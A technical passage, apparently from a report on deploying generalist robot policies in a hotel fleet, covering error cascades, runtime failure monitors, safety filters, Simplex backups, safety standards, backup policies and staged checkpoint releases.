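The researchers measured $\lambda$ as 0.0288 events per robot-hour. With 96 robots and a ten-minute restart, $A$ is 68.5%, a little lower than the 74% in the table because the formula measures working time and the replay counts episodes. With 1,024 robots, $A$ would be only 16.9%, because almost 30 events an hour would each stop the whole fleet. If only the affected robots stop, the expected loss stays at 1.3% at any fleet size, as long as the fault rate and the repair time per robot don't change.

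This result holds only for faults that begin with individual robots or small groups of them. The model explicitly excludes shared failures of the cloud servers and the link. If the link had gone down, all 96 robots would have run out of new movements, and restarting them one by one would not have helped. The failure in Wuhan may have been of this kind.

The control system would not have stopped a bad policy from spreading either, since it sent updated weights to the fleet throughout the day. The final policy in this run packed the phone correctly in 98.3% of trials on two robots that had taken no part in the training, up from 79.2% at the start. But a policy trained on the experience of only eight robots did worse than the one it started from, both at packing phones and at assembling a stool. Installing it across a fleet would have made every robot worse at its job without causing any computer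 or network fault.

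## How does one error spread during a task, and can a monitor catch it?

A failed episode often begins with a small error. Suppose a hotel robot grips a tumbler two centimetres too high, so the glass tilts as the arm lifts it. People held glasses upright in the training demonstrations, so the policy has had hardly any training with tilted ones, and its next movement is likely to be worse than the first. That leaves the glass in an even less familiar position. This is a cascade because each error helps cause the next, even if the first came from a defect that many tasks share.

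### Why long tasks are so unforgiving

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much damage such cascades can do. They considered a policy $\pi$ that imitates an expert $\pi^*$ over $T$ steps. In the situations the expert gets into, the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the expected total cost $J$ satisfies

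$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first error, and that error can spoil up to $T$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and the policy never recovers from an error, it will spend on average about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. A policy that recovered immediately would average 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps, respectively.

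The formula gives an upper limit, and a policy that receives new images every half second can often do better. But developers usually measure errors on demonstrations, which contain few mistakes to recover from, so a low error on them doesn't show how the policy will perform after its first mistake.

Ross and Bagnell published a remedy with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The developer trains a policy on demonstrations, lets it run, and asks an expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the policy, and repeats the process. The policy now has examples of tilted glasses and how to straighten them. After enough rounds, the limit becomes

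$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the policy itself gets into, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always straighten the glass within three steps, $u$ is about 3, and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. If the glass shatters, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the cost can again grow with $T^2$. DAgger therefore helps most with errors that the expert can still undo.

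Even without cascades, long tasks are hard. If a task has ten stages and the robot completes each one 95% of the time, it completes all ten about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. To complete the whole task 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% per stage. This calculation assumes that a completed stage leaves the next one as easy as usual. A robot that puts a tumbler down at the very edge of the counter has completed the stage, but its chance of completing the next one may be well below 95%.

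### Errors that outlast their cause

A fault can make a robot less likely to complete a task even after the fault is gone. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for a number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot completed the task. Jo and colleagues conclude that the fault had moved the robot too far from the states covered by the policy's training. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the arm pushed objects out of reach while the joint was locked.

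When researchers kept a joint locked for the whole episode, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.6% to an average of 48.4% over the seven joints. Some of these tasks were physically impossible with a locked joint, but the policy also failed more often when the arm could still reach every position it needed. Average success was only 61.4% when the researchers instead multiplied a joint's friction by 150.

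The researchers also tried to correct the movements. One method was given the identity of the locked joint and recalculated each step to bring the gripper as close as possible to the policy's target. Average success fell slightly in that comparison, from 48.6% to 46.8%. A second method, J-PARC, is a small network trained to steer the arm back towards the path it would have taken without the fault. It raised success from 48.4% to 55.2%. Like DAgger, J-PARC learns from corrections in states the robot has drifted into.

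*RoboCasa-Shift* follows each household task through its stages to find where failures appear. Turning the camera by up to 6° and slightly blurring the image each reduced success by 18.8 percentage points. Of the new failures with the turned camera, 19.0% stopped at the first stage, compared with 36.4% of those with the blurred image. With 80 matched pairs of episodes per condition, these percentages probably represent about 4 of 21 failures and 8 of 22, which is weak evidence of a difference.

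The stage where a robot stops may also come after the stage where it went wrong. The program counts a stage as done once the robot completes it, even if the robot later undoes it. A poor grip during the first stage can therefore appear as a failure in the second.

Cheap hardware makes small errors more frequent. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four policies on four tasks, running 320 episodes on a low-cost arm with imprecise motors and some play in its joints. They sorted the failures into four types. In a repetition loop, the robot repeats movements without making progress. In a state mismatch, it continues as though an earlier step had worked, for example by making the carrying motion after failing to pick up the object. The other two are unstable grasps and poor alignment. Unstable execution, which covers bad grasps and loops, was the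 main source of failure for all the policies. Yu and Qiu gave each failed episode only one label, so their counts don't show how often a bad grasp led to a loop.

*FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for state mismatches. In successful demonstrations, the arm's position nearly always matches the progress of the task (an arm above the sink is holding a glass, for example), so a policy can learn to infer the stage of the task from the arm's position. If the gripper misses the glass and the arm still reaches the sink, the policy opens the gripper as if it held the glass. This reliance on arm position could also help explain why policies do so badly when the arm starts in an unusual pose.

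### Reading failure from inside the policy

A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the policy during an episode and raises an alarm if the policy is likely to fail. Many earlier monitors were trained for one task each, which suits a specialist policy. A hotel with a generalist policy would prefer one monitor for all twenty tasks, including tasks with no failure data.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a monitor might be able to detect failures. The study examined the numbers inside π0-FAST just before the model turns them into actions. When the robot was failing, these numbers tended to fall into the same region, regardless of the task. In one episode, they stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, and then moved into it.

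SAFE is a small network that converts these internal features into a failure score $s_t$ at each step. One version scores each step separately and adds up the results, while the other keeps a memory of earlier steps. For training, a person only has to label whether each episode succeeded. Training raises the scores throughout failed episodes and lowers them throughout successful ones.

To set the alarm, Gu and colleagues ran SAFE on successful episodes that they had kept out of training. They calculated the average score $\mu_t$ at each time and added a margin $h_t$. The alarm goes off if

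$$s_t > \mu_t + h_t$$

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits false alarms, sets the margin. If the user sets the limit at 10%, a new successful episode has at most a 10% chance of ever triggering the alarm. This guarantee requires new episodes to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It doesn't limit missed failures, so even a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

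Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST in simulation, with some tasks held out of its training. In random pairs of one failed and one successful episode, SAFE gave the failed episode the higher score 81% to 82% of the time on training tasks and 77% to 78% of the time on held-out tasks. The best alternative reached 73.9% on the held-out tasks. SAFE took less than a millisecond per step.

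This ability to generalize is an advantage of a shared policy. Twenty unrelated specialists would probably each have a different internal representation, so the hotel's supplier might need a monitor for each.

However, the 77% to 78% is based on the highest score from the whole episode, including after the robot has dropped the glass. SAFE's training also labels every step of a failed episode as a failure, even when the robot did well at first. Two later monitors try to fix this. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to find the most suspicious moment in each failed episode and score it higher than the most suspicious moment in a successful one. The monitor's alarms came close to the times people had marked as the start of the failure, although it was never given those times.

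Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used marked failure times to train their monitor, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed episode before the failure. They reasoned that a monitor trained on what follows a failure learns to recognise a robot that has already failed. The change improved their measure of early detection on unseen tasks by up to 30% over the best learned alternative.

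### How much warning, and how many false alarms?

An alarm is useful only if the task can still be saved. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) therefore measured warning time relative to a point of no return, after which the policy's estimated chance of success never rose above 10%. To find this point, they saved the simulator's state at many moments in each episode, restored it, and let the policy try again from there.

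They ran OpenVLA on LIBERO's ten long tasks, where it succeeded 51.6% of the time, and tested a simple monitor on 95 episodes held out from the monitor's training data. The last two columns of the table are calculated for a more reliable robot that fails in 10 of 100 episodes.

| Alarm threshold | Successful episodes with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Typical warning | Useful alarms per 100 episodes | False alarms per 100 episodes |
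|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps | 8.8 | 57.6 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps | 5.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps | 3.3 | 12.6 |

Even at the strictest threshold, false alarms would outnumber useful ones by almost four to one, partly because the robot in the calculation rarely fails, so there are many more successes to flag by mistake. As policies improve and fail less often, false alarms will make up an even larger share of the total unless monitors improve too.

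LIBERO normally runs at 20 steps a second, so 70 steps take about 3.5 seconds and 190 steps about 9.5. The robot can stop by itself in 3.5 seconds, but that is hardly enough time for a person to look at the camera image and take over. The test may understate what a person could achieve, though, because its point of no return is when OpenVLA can no longer recover, and a human operator might still be able to rescue a tumbler after that.

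Podolinsky and colleagues try to control both kinds of error. Their procedure looks for an alarm threshold $h$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\left(\text{FPR}(h) \le \alpha \;\text{ and }\; \text{TPR}_{\text{early}}(h) \ge \beta\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

FPR is the share of successful episodes with a false alarm, and $\text{TPR}_{\text{early}}$ is the share of failures flagged by the time they begin. For example, the user could ask for an FPR of at most 10% and a $\text{TPR}_{\text{early}}$ of at least 80%, with 95% confidence. If no threshold meets both targets, the procedure doesn't certify one.

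In tests on familiar tasks, both targets held in every experimental run where the procedure had certified a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of the certified runs. That is much better than the 0% to 21% for other monitors, but a supplier can't treat it as a guarantee, especially since users will keep giving a generalist new tasks.

### Does the monitor fail along with the policy?

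A monitor that reads the policy's features can fail for the same reason as the policy. If the backbone fails to register a clear tumbler, its features may contain no sign of the tumbler for the monitor to detect.

The monitor may still detect the consequences. Rogers and colleagues found one internal signal in OpenVLA that became strong when the arm hovered almost motionless near its target. Of the 30 episodes in which it was strongest, 29 failed, and they came from four different tasks. A robot that can't locate a tumbler might get stuck in a similar way. The signal would be less useful if the robot picked up something else without hesitating.

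Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested how well a monitor works under a disturbance it wasn't trained on. They covered part of the image with a black rectangle, which reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%, and trained a simple monitor to recognise the steps just before a failure. On such episodes, the monitor ranked 97.2% of pairs of steps correctly. When they shifted the image instead, without retraining the monitor, this dropped to 68.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The 97.2% figure is also inflated, because they trained and tested the monitor on the same tasks and starting states.

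With an ordinary threshold, the same monitor raised 3.32 warnings per episode on undisturbed images. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA also fails in many undisturbed episodes. But hotel staff would soon ignore warnings that came about three times per task.

The results support a moderate version of the objection. A monitor that reads the policy's features can lose much of its accuracy under an unfamiliar disturbance, which is also when the policy is likely to fail. It was still not useless under the one disturbance that Mahato and Ren could test. They also changed the colours of the image, but this caused no failures for the monitor to predict. Such a monitor is also specific to one policy, so an update that changes the features may make its threshold wrong for all twenty tasks.

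### Watching the movements instead

A monitor can instead ignore the features and look only at the commands the policy sends to the motors. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, compared several such signals in simulation. Despite the title, the three policies tested are smaller models without a backbone pretrained on images and text. VQ-BeT chooses from a fixed set of movements, Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a movement, and ACT outputs movements in chunks. The first two pushed a T-shaped block across a table, and ACT passed a cube between two arms.

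The table shows the share of pairs in which the failed episode had the higher value. Jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes.

| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of direction | 93% | 79% | 91% |
| Jerk | 88% | 41% | 69% |
| Movements over the speed limit | 69% | 41% | 52% |

Frequent changes of direction were a good sign of failure for all three policies, probably because a robot that goes back and forth is making little progress. Speed was a nearly useless sign for two of them. With Diffusion Policy, successful episodes exceeded the speed limit slightly more often than failed ones, since they involved larger and more confident movements. A speed limit can still protect people from a hard collision, but a robot that stays below it may be failing at its task.

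Gupta calculated these values over whole episodes, 100 for each of the first two policies and 50 for ACT, so they don't show how early an alarm would come. π0 and OpenVLA also may not behave the same way. Gupta acknowledges that monitors of this kind miss a smooth movement towards the wrong object because it looks normal. This could matter a lot, because most of π0.5's failures in the test mentioned earlier came from choosing the wrong object.

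A related signal comes from action chunks. When the robot discards the end of one chunk and computes a new one, it has two plans for the same moment. If these plans differ a lot, the policy may be failing. A method called STAC measures the difference. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, STAC was the best monitor for π0-FAST on unseen tasks, with 85.3% of pairs ranked correctly, but for π0 on the same benchmark it ranked 47.9% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. STAC also requires several plans per step, and computing ten instead of one slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST by 2.2.

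### A second model as judge

A separate model that watches the video could notice a wrong object. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. STAC is meant to detect erratic movement, and the vision-language model is meant to detect when a robot moves smoothly but makes no progress.

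*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models as judges of 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77%. On assembly tasks, where success often depends on whether two parts actually touch, no model exceeded 60%. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to judge that the robot had succeeded, which is the more dangerous mistake for a monitor. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures mostly did worse than general ones.

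These judges could watch the complete attempt, so a live monitor with only the first half of the video would probably do worse. But the test left out the strongest models available by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Speed is also a problem. In Park and colleagues' experiments, their small monitor was 13.1% more accurate than a vision-language model and more than 2,000 times as fast, although it read the policy's own features.

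A monitor that runs as a separate model may still share the policy's errors. The second-best judge in FailBench was Google's Gemma-4, and π0.7's backbone was initialized from Gemma3. If both models learned from similar images and both overlook clear glass, the policy may fail to pick up a glass and the judge may still mark the grasp as successful.

Giving the monitor a different sensor is a better way to keep its errors independent of the policy's. J-PARC detects faulty joints from the joints' recent movements, so a dirty camera can't stop it from detecting a stiff elbow. Comparing the camera image with the joint readings worked as a defence against printed patches for a similar reason. For the contact problems in FailBench, a force sensor in the gripper would probably help more than a larger video model, because it can directly detect whether the gripper is holding anything.

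Combining monitors can increase false alarms. Suppose two monitors each miss 30% of failures and each raise a false alarm in 10% of successful episodes. If their errors are independent and either one can stop the robot, together they miss 9% of failures but raise false alarms in 19% of successful episodes. If they miss exactly the same failures, the combined miss rate stays at 30%, and the second monitor may still add false alarms.

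### Retry, reset or ask someone

When the monitor detects a failure, the simplest response is to try again. In the ten-stage task, retrying each failed stage once could raise overall success from 60% to 97.5%, if the robot notices every failure and the second attempt also works 95% of the time. But some failures have a lasting cause, such as a tumbler that the policy can't locate. If half of all failures are of this kind and retrying never fixes them, overall success rises only to about 77%.

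A robot that retries from nearly the same position is likely to make the same movement and fail the same way, as in the repetition loops on the low-cost arm. Zhao and colleagues designed FLARE to avoid this. Between the stages of a demonstration, they move the simulated arm to a random position and then back to where the next stage begins. They train the policy only on the movement back. The policy learns to start each stage from many positions, and relies less on the arm's position to infer how far the task has progressed. Like DAgger, FLARE adds unfamiliar states to the training data, but they come from random movements rather than the policy's own mistakes, so they may miss some of the states that matter.

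Retrying doesn't help if the scene has changed, for example if a cup has fallen over. FLARE then uses a reset skill, such as standing the cup up again. To develop these skills, a language model reviews videos of failures and identifies the object that needs resetting. People then demonstrate the repair, typically 10 to 20 times per skill, and a program generates more recordings from these demonstrations. Each reset skill has its own LoRA weights, so learning to right a cup doesn't change how the robot makes coffee. During the task, another multimodal model decides when to switch to a reset. Zhao and colleagues report that the whole system improved success on difficult tasks, but it relies on the kind of model judgment that FailBench found unreliable.

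Resetting can also stop an error from spreading to the next task. Without a reset, for example, a dishwashing job would start with a tumbler lying on its side in the sink.

The right response depends on what went wrong, which a single failure score doesn't show. VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten types of failure it is, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. In real-robot trials, Podolinsky and colleagues used these predictions to adjust the policy's internal activity after an alarm, and they report that this improved success. The predictions are far from certain, since they count a prediction as correct if the right type is among its top three.

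When neither a retry nor a reset works, the robot can ask a person. People are good at handling unusual problems such as broken glass, but their time is limited. Suppose the hotel's twenty robots each run ten episodes an hour and fail in 10% of them. With the strictest threshold in Rogers and colleagues' table, staff would receive about 25 false alarms and 7 timely warnings an hour, or roughly one call every two minutes, plus any alarms that came too late. A defect that affected all the robots at once could overload the staff, as happened during the San Francisco blackout. It therefore makes sense for a robot to retry first when a retry is harmless, and to call someone if it fails again. If a wrong movement could break something or hurt a guest, the robot should call immediately.

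The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits. Standing still is fine if it is holding a towel, but if it is pouring from a jug, it should first tilt the jug upright. If the policy can no longer do that reliably, a separate controller has to do it.

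## How can engineers keep one fault from reaching every task?

A defect in the hotel's shared model enters a checkpoint, which the supplier releases and the robots load. The policy then makes bad movements in one task after another. Better training can prevent some defects, and runtime monitors can catch some failures in progress. The practices in this table limit the damage even when the policy stays defective.

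| Practice | What it can prevent | Evidence for generalist policies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter that corrects movements | A bad command causing a collision | Measured benefit, mostly in simulation |
| Limits on force and speed, emergency stops | A bad movement causing serious harm | Carried over from industrial robots |
| Backup policy with a different design | One defect stopping every robot | Carried over from software and nuclear engineering; a different design can match the success rate |
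| Success threshold for every task | The release of a checkpoint that has lost a skill | Carried over from software, though task-by-task tests do reveal lost skills |
| Staged release and rollback | A bad checkpoint reaching the whole fleet or staying there | Carried over from software |
| Signed checkpoints | Robots loading altered weights | Carried over from software |
| Local fallback | A network fault leaving robots without a safe movement | Carried over from industrial control |
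| Version records | Staff mistaking one shared defect for many separate ones | Carried over from software and manufacturing |

### A simple controller that can override the policy

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a much simpler one. The complex controller performs the task but isn't guaranteed to be safe. The simple one typically just halts the machine or makes a few safe movements, so engineers can verify it. A monitor selects which one controls the machine. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system is running.

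The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to succeed. Suppose a guest walks towards a hotel robot at speed $v_h$ while its gripper moves towards the guest at speed $v_r$. The robot takes a time $t$ to react and then brakes at a rate $a$. It has to react while the guest is still at least this far away:

$$D = v_h\left(t + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r t + \frac{v_r^2}{2a}$$

The first term is how far the guest walks before the arm stops, and the other two add up to how far the gripper travels in that time. If the guest walks at 1.6 m/s, the gripper moves at 1 m/s, the reaction takes 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes at 5 m/s², $D$ is 0.68 m. If engineers can verify only half that braking rate, $D$ rises to 1.1 m, and the monitor will interrupt the policy more often even if the arm brakes faster than the verified rate.

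In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) also argue, in general terms, that a learned controller can have only as much freedom as engineers can certify for its backup. Their design increases this freedom by choosing between several backups. In tests of path following for mobile robots, it kept the robot safe both when they injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation made errors.

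Simplex suits generalist policies because nobody can verify billions of weights for every possible instruction. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends limiting what the learned controller may do rather than verifying it completely. If the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the backup, the supplier can also retrain the policy without repeating that argument. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems removes this advantage. A supplier could also easily lose it by tuning the monitor only on situations the old policy got into, because a retrained policy may get into others.

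### How well does a safety filter work?

A safety filter changes the policy's commands as little as possible instead of replacing the policy. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS and added it to π0.5 without retraining the policy. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the object that the robot is most likely to hit. Other programs locate that object with depth cameras and enclose it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. At each step, the filter solves

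$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h \ge -10h$$

Here $u$ is the movement command, $h$ is the gap between the ellipsoids and $\dot h$ is how fast the gap changes. When the gap is 10 cm, it may shrink at up to 1 m/s. At 1 cm, the limit is 0.1 m/s, so the gripper slows down as it gets closer and in theory never touches the obstacle. If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter doesn't change it.

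Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on 16 LIBERO tasks, with obstacles placed near the target or in the robot's way. In this table, an episode can count as successful even if it includes a collision.

| Tasks | No collision, π0.5 alone | No collision, with AEGIS | Success, π0.5 alone | Success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
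| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |

A single filter reduced collisions in all four groups, which is good evidence that a separate layer can contain a weakness shared by many tasks. Success also rose in three groups, because a robot that knocks over an obstacle often can't finish its task. For example, the fallen obstacle may hide the target.

The long tasks are the exception. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in training, such as unusually high ones, and that the policy may then fail to recover, which may explain the lower success rate. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds guidance back towards the task and reports fewer collisions and more successes on average than AEGIS.

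AEGIS takes only about 0.36 milliseconds of computing time per step, but the robot still hit something in 31% of episodes. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the filter finds the right obstacle and measures it correctly, and the guarantee covers only the gripper. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) extends the protection to other parts of the arm and to moving obstacles.

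The filter can also be a common cause of failure, because every task depends on it and, like a monitor, it can share the policy's blind spots. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) saves computation by using the policy's internal signal of where it is attending, but a policy that attends to the wrong object could then mislead the filter too. Jayaraj adds that even a cautious correction can cause a new failure if it delays contact.

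### Limits that don't depend on understanding the scene

Simpler limits avoid most of these perception problems. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes eight unattended robot stations whose grippers close with limited force, so a gripper that meets an obstacle stalls instead of pushing until something breaks. *LabGuard* (2026) keeps a robot's hand inside a fixed box and each joint below 80% of its maximum speed, but it does not claim a full safety guarantee.

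*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) shows on real hardware that a filter can keep a robot within its joint limits, though the learned policy it tested was not a generalist one. Without the filter, the policy moved a joint past its limit and triggered a safety shutdown. But the researchers also found that one robot's actual mass differed from its official description by more than 8 kg, over 10% of its weight, and an error in the robot's description can make even a verified controller wrong.

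Limits on force and speed work the same way for every task and every checkpoint, which makes them especially valuable for a generalist. However, a robot can still pour water over a laptop without exceeding them.

### What the standards cover

ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the main standard for industrial robots. The third edition of its first part replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). It covers emergency stops, which a person triggers, and protective stops, which a safeguard can trigger automatically. It also covers limits on speed, force and stopping distance, and monitoring of the robot's distance from people. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements.

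ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude the public, so it doesn't cover a robot that cleans rooms among hotel guests. The standard also treats safe work alongside people as a property of the application, not the robot, which poses another difficulty for generalists. Validating a hotel robot to carry towels near staff doesn't establish that it can safely carry knives near them.

Humanoids don't yet have a comparable standard. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. By June 2026, ISO had opened a consultation on a committee draft, an early version that national members review. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that the group writing the standard, which has more than 120 experts from 17 countries, aims to publish it around May 2028. This standard will also exclude places open to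 the public.

China may set binding rules sooner. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced plans for mandatory national standards on humanoids, including their electrical and mechanical safety, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The ministry invited comments until 9 December, so the requirements may still take some time.

### When stopping is dangerous

An industrial arm's brakes usually hold it still when someone cuts the power, but a two-legged robot may fall on the person who pressed the stop button. Some humanoids weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. The German company Neura Robotics has designed its humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself. Dexmate, a Californian company, avoids the problem of falling by mounting its robot's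 arms on a heavy wheeled base.

Engineers could also control where a robot falls. *FAITH* (2026) describes a controller that is meant to keep a humanoid away from a protected area, and to limit the harm if it can't. In demonstrations, a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, recovered from a light push and could fall away from boxes that marked the area. The paper gives no failure rates on hardware and no formal guarantee. The controller is also learned, so it lacks the main advantage of a Simplex backup, which is that engineers can verify it.

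Stopping a robot can also be unsafe when it is carrying something. An arm holding a tray of glasses can usually freeze in place, but a suction gripper may drop its load when it loses power. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that companies should approve in advance how a robot exits its task when it loses permission to continue. A robot carrying a full tray, for example, could lower it onto the nearest table.

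A generalist needs more of these exits than a specialist does, and each one makes the backup controller harder to verify. A user could also request a task for which nobody has approved an exit. The supplier could refuse such requests, but that would make the robot less general. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) conclude that stopping safely and resuming work is not yet a central goal of research on robot foundation models. They sorted 21 groups of methods by the main work that remains before a robot can use them, and put none under safety and recovery.

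### Backup policies that fail differently

A safe stop protects the hotel's guests but leaves the beds unmade. To keep the work going, the hotel needs a backup that can do the task without sharing the policy's defects. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) shows why different designs may still fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities work independently from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases.

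Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. In a few cases, eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were simply harder, so different people made mistakes in the same places. Using different designs can still help, but engineers can't calculate the benefit by multiplying failure rates.

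Different robot policies may fail in similar cases. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DEM, a policy with no vision-language backbone. DEM processes images and text in separate networks and combines them in its action head. On 18 simulated kitchen tasks, DEM succeeded in 55.6% of episodes, π0.5 in 54.6%, and GR00T N1.7 in 56.9%. On three assembly tasks with a real robot, DEM succeeded in 66% of episodes and GR00T in 68%.

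A policy with a different design can therefore perform about as well, at least on tasks it was trained on. It can also use less energy. DEM used about 2 joules of GPU energy per action chunk, compared with about 32 for π0.5.

Sun and colleagues did not compare which episodes π0.5 and DEM failed in, but their results suggest a range for how often both would fail. If the failures were independent, both would fail in about 20% of episodes. But both policies did worst at picking up and placing objects and best at pressing buttons, and if their failures were independent only within each of the eight types of task, the figure would be about 23%. If the failures overlapped as much as the success rates allow, it would be 43%. A hotel that used DEM as a backup for π0.5 could therefore still see roughly 20% to 43% of episodes fail, or more if the first attempt leaves the scene in a mess.

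All these policies also learned from the same demonstrations. If those demonstrations included no clear glass, changing the backbone wouldn't help, as Cohen and colleagues showed in their work on missing data. A backup trained on separate recordings would be more independent, but the supplier would have to collect the data twice and maintain two models. This is probably worthwhile only for the few tasks a hotel can't do without.

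### A threshold for every task

Some faults don't need a backup because the supplier can stop them with a release gate, a test that a checkpoint must pass before any customer receives it. Every task needs its own threshold because an average score isn't enough, as the block-stacking checkpoint showed.

Suppose the old checkpoint succeeds in 98% of episodes on each of the hotel's twenty tasks. The supplier runs the new checkpoint for 200 episodes per task and rejects it if it fails more than ten episodes on any task. If its success rate on one task has dropped to 90%, the chance of missing that drop is about 0.8%. A checkpoint as good as the old one has about a 5% chance of being rejected, because it has a 0.25% chance of exceeding ten failures on each of the twenty tasks. A stricter threshold would reject many more good checkpoints.

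This test takes 4,000 episodes. At two minutes each, that is about 133 robot-hours per release. Simulation can reduce the robot time, but only for failures that the simulator reproduces. The supplier should also spread the episodes over many rooms and camera positions.

The gate is useful only if the robots run exactly what the supplier tested. So the supplier should give each release a fixed version number that covers the weights and everything else that affects movement, including the prompts, the monitor's thresholds and the software that scales the sensor readings. Toyota's error in normalising its data shows that a fault outside the weights can also affect every task.

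### Ten robots before a thousand

In a staged release, the supplier first installs the new checkpoint on a few robots. Suppose it has 1,000 robots in many hotels, each completing 20 episodes a day, and it updates ten of them. After one day, it has results from 200 episodes with the new checkpoint.

The supplier should expect about four failures if the success rate is still 98%, and about twenty if it has fallen to 90%. If the supplier halts the release at ten failures, it will stop a good checkpoint less than 1% of the time and let the bad one through less than 1% of the time. Meanwhile, the other 990 robots keep working with the old checkpoint.

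The same trial is almost useless for rare failures. If the new checkpoint makes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 episodes, the chance of seeing it that day is

$$1 - (1-0.0001)^{200} \approx 2\%$$

Once all 1,000 robots have the checkpoint, they will make about two such movements a day. The supplier would have to run the ten robots for about 150 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Updating 100 robots on the second day would raise the chance of seeing one that day to 18%, but it would expose more guests. Staged release thus protects a fleet from frequent failures, but engineers have to rely mainly on each robot's safety controls to protect against rare and dangerous ones.

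The trial can also miss a drop in one task's success rate. Splitting 200 episodes across twenty tasks leaves only ten per task. If the success rate for folding towels has dropped from 98% to 90%, there is still a 35% chance that all ten attempts succeed. A staged release therefore can't replace testing each task separately.

Which robots go first also matters. If episodes on the same robot have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 episodes provide only about as much information as 69 independent ones. Ten robots in ten different hotels are a better choice than ten on one floor because the robots in different hotels are more likely to encounter a condition that triggers a shared defect.

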